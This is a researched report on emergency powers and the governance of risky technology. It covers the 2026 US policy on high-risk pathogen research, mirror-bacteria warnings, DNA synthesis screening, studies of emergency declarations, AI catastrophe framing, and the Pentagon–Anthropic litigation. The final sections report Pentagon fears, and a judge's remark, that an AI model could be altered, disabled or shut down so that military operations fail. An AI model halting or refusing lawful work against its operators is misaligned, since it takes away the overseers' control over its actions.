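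Unlike the 2014 pause, this one applied to any germ. It also continued after the new policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the paused projects would stay paused until NIH issued its own instructions, which were due in mid-November. As of 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the instructions as pending.

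### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal money for an experiment if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making a germ or toxin more harmful, which a footnote says includes creating mirror organisms;
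2. weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the germ resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
7. bringing back an extinct or eradicated germ.

The last would cover work like the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which American government scientists and their colleagues published in 2005.

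An experiment that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a review. The scientist first declares in writing whether the proposal could fall under the policy. If so, a committee at the scientist's institution analyses the risks and benefits. A single national body then examines the proposal, normally within 90 days, and sends a recommendation to the funding agency. It can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls outside the policy. It must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which makes it much more open than the 2017 committee.

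Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, was only partly right when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer assess their own work. The agencies set up the review body and can reject its advice, and the White House has the final say on how each agency carries out the policy. Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* would go further by creating a Life Sciences Research Security Board with power to block funding, but Congress has not passed it.

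A scientist who finds that an experiment has become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years, and the government can hold the whole institution responsible. The policy also bans funding for work in "countries of concern", including China. Research done only on computers is generally exempt, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor how AI is used in biology.

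Officials can also ask for a 30-day review if they judge that the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. So an emergency declaration could speed up research that would ordinarily be reviewed for three months.

### Danger and vagueness

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, defended the ban by arguing that some of this research could endanger many American lives. People who live far from a laboratory could die in a pandemic that starts there, and nobody asks for their consent. That is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the scientists who want to do the experiment or the agency that wants the results.

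Some scientists who agree with this still dislike the policy. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told *Science* that it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (reprinted in SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. Gronvall added that scientists often do an experiment because they cannot predict the result, which makes it hard to promise one in advance.

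The policy's text supports them. Whether the government bans a project or only reviews it depends on whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" or a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy gives no numbers or examples for either term. It defines a "significant negative" consequence as one that is "substantially negative". A footnote says reviewers should weigh the benefits for new medicines, but the accompanying table lists the research as prohibited.

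Vague rules are sometimes justified, because a precise list soon goes out of date and invites people to design experiments that fall just outside it. The government describes the new policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. But many universities will avoid doubtful experiments if a wrong guess can lose them five years of funding. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research on how to detect, prevent and treat illness.

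The paused tuberculosis projects are the critics' best evidence so far. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so a lab escape is unlikely to cause a pandemic, while natural infections kill more than a million people a year. Some of the paused experiments may have been risky for other reasons. NIH could answer the critics by publishing its reasons for each pause.

### The warning about mirror life

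Mirror organisms, which the policy mentions only in that footnote, do not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

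In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria depend on those shapes too. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought that building one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project.

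Sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat in a world of ordinary molecules, and some scientists think a ban is premature. The only way to settle the question by experiment is to make the bacterium. But researchers lose little by waiting, because no laboratory is close to succeeding and the 2024 warning left them free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines. The scientists who issued the warning also published their evidence, so others could challenge it. Few alarms about biology since 1974 have come so far ahead of the danger or been so easy to act on without secrecy or haste.

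The American footnote applied their request to federal money. When *Science* covered the policy, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and a private laboratory in the United States could still legally try to build it.

### What funding rules cannot reach

The policy has a gap in its coverage of privately funded research. Institutions that take federal grants must identify and report dangerous experiments, even those funded by others. A company that takes no federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, though the policy implies that refusing might harm its chances of getting federal money later. The policy states that stopping all such research would require a new statute. NIH's 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines had the same weakness.

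Synthetic DNA is the clearest example. Biologists can order DNA online, made to their own design, and can now buy benchtop machines to make it themselves. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed. In the mid-2000s some companies voluntarily began to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous germs, and government advice came later. In April 2024 the Biden administration made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Trump's order of May 2025 also required a replacement for that framework.

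The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules. Scientists with federal money may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal standards institute has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must normally refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. The full rules apply from October 2027.

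This is an improvement on trusting companies to say that they screen. In comments to *Science*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, praised the change but doubted that the standards institute would get enough money to do the work in time (reported in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Most importantly, the policy does not cover customers without federal grants, and losing eligibility for a grant is unlikely to deter somebody planning an attack. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal grants may find it simpler to screen everybody, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers can save money by not screening.

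Manufacturers have asked for a law partly because careful firms have to compete with careless ones. In June 2026, some signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists researchers, security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) adds the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Bipartisan bills are before the House and Senate.

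Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that companies could gain too much influence over rules they helped to write. Hopkins also expects that requiring screening for sales in the American market would push foreign suppliers to adopt it. A law would also be harder for the next president to discard than the 2024 policies were. Congress passed the select agent law within nine months of the anthrax letters. Nobody is known to have made a weapon from mail-order DNA, and screening private orders is still voluntary more than twenty years after the poliovirus experiment.

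## What statistical studies and experiments show about emergencies

Case histories can show how an alarm changed who made a decision, but not how often this happens or whether things usually go better or worse afterwards. Some researchers have tried to find out by comparing many countries, mostly by counting formal emergency declarations and tracking what happened to institutions, rights and deaths. Others have run experiments that change a few words in a warning and measure people's opinions minutes later. Hardly any of the country comparisons concern new technologies, and some of the biggest decisions about new technologies, such as the American order on pathogen research in 2025, involved no emergency declaration.

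### Emergency declarations and democratic decline

The best-known estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

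The figure is a relative increase. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. Lührmann and Rooney measured democracy with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that surveys more than 3,000 experts, and found 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Their own summary, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), reports that when a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed 86 per cent of the time.

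Turkey is the main illustration. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 and closed 1,500 civil groups. The declaration clearly made this easier, but Turkish democracy might not have survived even without the declaration, since many observers thought it was already in decline.

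### Why declining democracies declare more emergencies

A leader who wants to avoid checks by the courts and parliament has a good reason to declare an emergency, and might damage democracy in other ways if they couldn't declare one. Comparing countries that declare emergencies with those that don't therefore involves a selection problem, because the two groups already differ before any declaration.

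A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 out of 100 democracies have leaders bent on ruling without limits. Ten of those 20 declare an emergency, and 5 of the 10 become less democratic, as do 5 of the 10 that don't declare one. Of the other 80 countries, 20 declare an emergency, and 1 of the 20 becomes less democratic, as do 3 of the 60 that don't declare one, which is the same rate. In total, 6 of the 30 countries with emergencies become less democratic (20 per cent), compared with 8 of the 70 without (about 11 per cent). Democracies with emergencies are 75 per cent more likely to become less democratic, even though emergencies do no harm in this example.

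A shared cause can have the same effect. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and such a crisis could also weaken a democracy by itself. In a later chapter, they identified major government crises, riots and revolutions as the most likely triggers.

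Lührmann and Rooney were aware of the difficulty. They compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse, and they adjusted for economic development and inequality. Such adjustments help when somebody has measured the hidden cause, but no data set records a president's secret intentions. The true effect of a declaration is therefore probably smaller than 75 per cent on average.

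The average may also hide a large difference between kinds of emergency. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, reports that in established democracies, emergencies declared over domestic man-made events are followed by democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters are not. This fits the idea that much depends on what the leader wants. It would also mean that the 75 per cent figure is too high for a flood and too low for an attempt to seize power.

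The Israel Democracy Institute compared five countries where democracy had declined, including India and Hungary. It described how emergency measures in 2018–19 helped India's government revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Such histories explain how leaders use emergency powers, but examples of decline, however many, cannot show how often a country declares an emergency and comes out of it without harm to its democracy.

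### Natural disasters and terrorism

Earthquakes are a better test because they do not depend on a leader's ambitions. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) describe an index of emergency powers they built from the text of constitutions. Nine in ten constitutions contain such powers. Half of the index covers how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other half covers the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

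Bjørnskov and Voigt used the index to study natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. They conclude that governments tend to use the extra powers for their own advantage rather than to save lives.

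The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Earthquakes may strike regardless of politics, but politicians write constitutions, and the kind of government that gives itself sweeping powers may also be bad at rescuing people for other reasons. If the powers themselves caused deaths, the harm should be greatest where governments used them, but the pattern was about the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that some governments use emergencies well and others abuse them, which would make an effect harder to detect. The study doesn't support the common claim that a stronger executive saves lives in a disaster, and it only weakly supports the claim that a stronger executive causes more deaths.

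Their work on terrorism has a similar weakness. Countries under a state of emergency after an attack became more repressive and were more likely to suffer further attacks. This held for countries with Western-style democratic constitutions and for a sample drawn mostly from North Africa and the Middle East. But governments have most reason to declare an emergency when they expect more attacks, as the French government did in November 2015, so the danger could just as easily have led to the declaration.

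### What happened during the pandemic

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare how governments responded to much the same threat. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that whether a government declared one depended in large part on political incentives, not just on public health, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

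They also found that many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Studies that count only declarations miss transfers of power like these. Serbia's constitution required parliament to confirm the state of emergency, but the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet.

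In a comparison of 144 countries during 2020, governments that violated democratic standards more did not report fewer covid deaths. But reported deaths are a poor measure, because a government can keep the count low by testing few people or hiding the results. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* instead uses excess mortality, the number of deaths above what a country would expect in normal times. It finds fewer excess deaths in countries with better democratic institutions, and argues that earlier studies favouring autocracies went wrong mainly because they relied on reported deaths.

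This is evidence against the view that open debate makes a government too slow to protect people. But the comparison covers whole political systems over a long period, and democracies declared emergencies too, so it does not show whether a particular emergency order helped or whether somebody had to act alone in the first 48 hours.

*The Bound Executive*, based on a survey of more than a hundred countries, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments were important in constraining national leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Pandemic Backsliding*, by Kolvani, Lundstedt and other V-Dem researchers (2021), found that violations of democratic standards came mostly early in the pandemic and then declined. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reported that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier.

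That decline counts against a strong ratchet effect, though one year is a short test, and some countries passed laws against "fake news" that outlasted the lockdowns. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* also notes a drawback of oversight, which is that courts sometimes made governments withdraw measures that were useful against the virus, including some quarantine and testing rules.

*COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of published research, cites evidence that already having the rule of law and a high level of electoral democracy reduced a country's risk of democratic backsliding during the pandemic. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether the pandemic made existing declines worse. Researchers blamed the pandemic for expanding executive power in Hungary, India and El Salvador, for example, but found no worsening of the decline in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

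Formal procedure may have limited abuses a little. Human rights treaties let a government suspend, or derogate from, some of its obligations in an emergency if it officially notifies the other parties. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that backsliding states that skipped the international procedures were more likely to use discriminatory measures and commit major rights violations. This finding has the same selection problem, because governments that meant to behave well may have been more willing to file the notice.

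### What frightened people will give up

Leaders find it easier to take new powers if the public is willing to grant them. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver analysed a national survey of Americans taken shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. Liberals generally supported those liberties more than conservatives did, but moved towards the conservative position when they felt a serious threat. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to give up civil liberties for security, however threatened they felt, and African Americans were much less willing than white or Latino respondents.

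For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed people in fifteen countries during the pandemic and gave some of them new information. People more exposed to health risks were more willing to give up liberties. The survey only measured fear, so some other difference between frightened and calm people could explain part of this link. The new information also changed people's answers. Willingness to give up liberties fell gradually as the pandemic went on, then levelled off. A law passed in alarm without a sunset clause can therefore outlast the public mood that produced it.

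Calling something an emergency seems to have much less effect than an actual attack or epidemic. For *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart showed Americans news about climate change that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The wording made little difference to how engaged people felt, and "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. Most Americans had by then heard about climate change for decades, which may be why a new label had little effect. *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (2021), a review of the wider research by James Patterson and colleagues, lists ways the effects can vary but reaches no general verdict.

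### Stories about AI catastrophe

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often say that these warnings distract people from harms already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

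The stories about catastrophe modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group rated as much more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points.

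In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that favoured the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment.

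The experiments are evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about what ordinary readers worry about just after seeing a headline. Critics can still argue that catastrophe takes up legislators' time or research funders' money, which are limited in a way that worry is not, because the experiments did not test that.

Messages about extinction may also be poor at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that personal harms, such as losing work, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise more concern. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public about AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

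### Whom people want to decide about AI

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether describing AI as a catastrophe changes who people want to make decisions about it. Researchers usually ask how likely a disaster is and how much priority it deserves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for instance, asked an audience at Harvard both questions before and after a talk by Nate Soares on the threat of extinction from AI. Soares leads a research institute that campaigns on the subject.

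The closest evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

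People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large and varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred companies to governments, the Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

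Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The worried group wanted safety more strongly, but the two groups differed much less on who should write the rules and at what level. This suggests that fear changes what people want from regulation more than whom they trust to provide it. The comparison can't establish that fear was the cause, because Lundgren and Tallberg didn't assign it at random. Everyone read a balanced description of risks and benefits, and the worried participants were already worried before the study.

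The survey also offered only governments or companies as rule-makers. It did not ask people to choose between a legislature, a panel of scientists and a president, or between published and classified evidence, though an emergency framing tends to change these choices. Researchers could test this effect by warning half the participants of imminent catastrophe, giving the other half a calmer account of the same risk, and offering everyone those options. The results would still cover only public opinion, and the public did not know about decisions such as the surveillance order of 2001.

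## AI from 2023: expert warnings and executive power over companies

A few researchers had argued for decades that AI might one day destroy humanity, but presidents and prime ministers hardly ever discussed this before 2023. That changed within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale dangers, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory paused. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories refused, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

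In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Paul Berg and his colleagues had put off their own experiments when they raised the alarm about gene splicing in 1974, but the company heads kept building AI, and some asked for regulation instead. Two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. Critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules their smaller competitors could not afford. That may be true, but a company that sincerely fears the technology would also gain little by stopping alone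 if it expected its rivals to continue.

Officials soon repeated the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October and added that people need not lose sleep over it yet. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not agree to any exceptional measure.

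### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

Two days earlier President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Its strongest part relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Act gives presidents three main powers:

- They can make companies accept contracts for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders.
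- They can lend money and promise purchases to expand the production of things the country needs.
- They can demand information from companies, such as reports and business records, to see what industry can supply.

The president can use any of these powers without declaring an emergency, though a declaration removes some of the limits on the second. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to cover energy and disaster preparation. President Trump used it to get ventilators in 2020, and Biden used it to get baby formula in 2022. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done dozens of times.

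Biden's order used the power to demand information from companies that were training very large models or planning to. They had to tell the Commerce Department what they were doing and give it the results of their safety tests. They also had to report how they protected a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. These rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

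Owners of computer clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in about eleven and a half days. No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so it covered the next generation of models rather than existing ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount.

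Defenders of the reporting requirement could say that it gave the government early notice of dangerous abilities with little burden on companies, which needed no permission to build or release anything. Republicans in Congress and some trade groups objected that the Defense Production Act was meant to get things produced, and that Biden was using it to regulate an industry without a vote. They had a point, because a wartime supply law is an odd basis for supervising software and Congress had not debated this use of it. The Act also lets the government keep companies' reports confidential, so officials would learn safety test results that the public and most outside researchers would not see.

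Companies began reporting by early 2024, and that September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and remove whatever held back American AI.

After the federal reporting duty ended, California adopted the same threshold in a September 2025 law for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish their safety policies, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. The law gives the public more information than Biden's order did, and a new governor cannot revoke it by executive order.

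### Who gets to define the risk

Biden's officials chose computing power as their measure partly because it is easy to count. It is a rough guide to danger at best, and it does not settle how much danger is acceptable or who should decide.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had raised that problem in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of the academic study of human extinction. They argued that the field was small and unrepresentative of humanity, and that many of its leading thinkers shared an unusual vision of a vast, technologically advanced future. Someone with that vision may see losing that future as the worst possible catastrophe and accept drastic measures, such as worldwide surveillance, to prevent it. Most people, who had not been consulted, might weigh those things differently. Cremer and Kemp wanted a much wider range of people to help define and judge the risks, partly for fairness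 and partly because a group whose members share the same assumptions will miss its own mistakes.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI companies use talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify standards weaker than the military's traditional ones, while selling models to the military. Engineers who build reactors or aircraft have to meet risk limits that somebody else has set, but AI companies mostly set their own. They do this in policies that list which abilities would make them add protections, and they can rewrite those policies.

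The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the nuclear industry, because the Atomic Energy Commission kept its doubts about reactors private for so long. But that history supports the main point, since the commission became more careful once outsiders could question it.

The usual argument for leaving these decisions to experts is that judging the risks takes knowledge that most people lack, some of which the law forbids them to have. A company cannot properly check whether its model could help somebody build an atomic bomb, because much of the relevant physics is restricted data. Starting in 2024, Anthropic therefore had the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, run tests on its models that a citizens' panel could not have run.

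This is a good argument for letting cleared specialists run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what to do about the results. The cleared members of the 1996 encryption committee found that the main policy choices did not depend on secret information, but nobody has checked whether the same is true for AI.

People on both sides draw on the history of atomic weapons. Hatz's 2025 review of 43 scholarly works that use the nuclear analogy found four main uses. Some researchers study how scientists and officials behaved while a dangerous technology was still new. Others study arms races and deterrence, look for models for an international agency or treaty, or copy the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Critics object that AI is too different because uranium is scarce and hard to hide, while anyone can copy software, and because private companies rather than governments build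 the leading models. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but still thinks the comparison is useful as a source of warnings about what failed and as a way to get a hearing for proposals that would otherwise seem too radical.

A president who regards AI as a weapon like the atomic bomb may also expect to control decisions about it in the same way.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

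In 2026 a company and the U.S. government fought over who could rule out particular uses of an AI model. The fullest account of how the dispute started is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

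That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That would have been a much more forceful use of the Act than Biden's. The president can plainly make a company serve the government first, but it is less clear whether he can also make it drop its terms of use. No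 court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed, dated 3 March.

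The change since 2023 fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's distinction between the language of risk and the language of threat. In his order, Biden treated AI as a source of possible accidents and misuse, and asked for test results. Trump and Hegseth described an American company as an adversary.

### The government's case

Amodei, unlike the president, had not been elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". An army can't easily plan around a supplier that decides for itself whether to allow some lawful uses, especially if soldiers come to depend on the product. British officials made a similar argument about Apple's encryption, and the signers of the 2023 letter had also objected to leaving such choices to company heads.

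The Pentagon also had more specific worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the company had suggested that the military could phone it for permission to make an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that, according to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January.

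Anthropic answered that it had never tried to stop an operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to this one. It also said it could not switch off or alter a model once the military had installed it.

By threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act, the government treated Claude as essential in the same week that it treated it as a danger. These positions seem inconsistent but can go together, because a supplier that the military needs but does not trust is a bigger problem than one it can easily replace. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal finding, to say that "we are very close here" on a contract.

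### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Challenges under a broader law, from 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the label under the older law. The order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

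The D.C. Circuit took a different approach to the label under the 2018 law, refusing on 8 April to suspend it while the case went on. The judges did so although they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war. When a court weighs the matter this way, the government will nearly always win at the first stage. The judges did at least speed up the case.

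Lin gave final judgment on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security, but examined its justification, which consisted entirely of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its statement that it could not trust Anthropic.

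Much of the memorandum's evidence for distrusting Anthropic concerned the company's remarks to the press. Lin therefore found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. The government was also still discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

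Lin also ruled that Hegseth had violated the 2010 law and that the company should have had a hearing before the penalties rather than after. The judge wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which had backed the government in court, agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

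### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit accepted much of that argument on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the label under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's account sets out the main steps:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The person does not need a bad motive. The question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
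2. Anthropic may be unable to reach an installed model, but it shapes each new version in training, and the military will need new versions.
3. Hegseth gave no advance notice, but this did no harm in the end, because Anthropic received the evidence on 19 March, replied, and had its objections rejected on 3 June.
4. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

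Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

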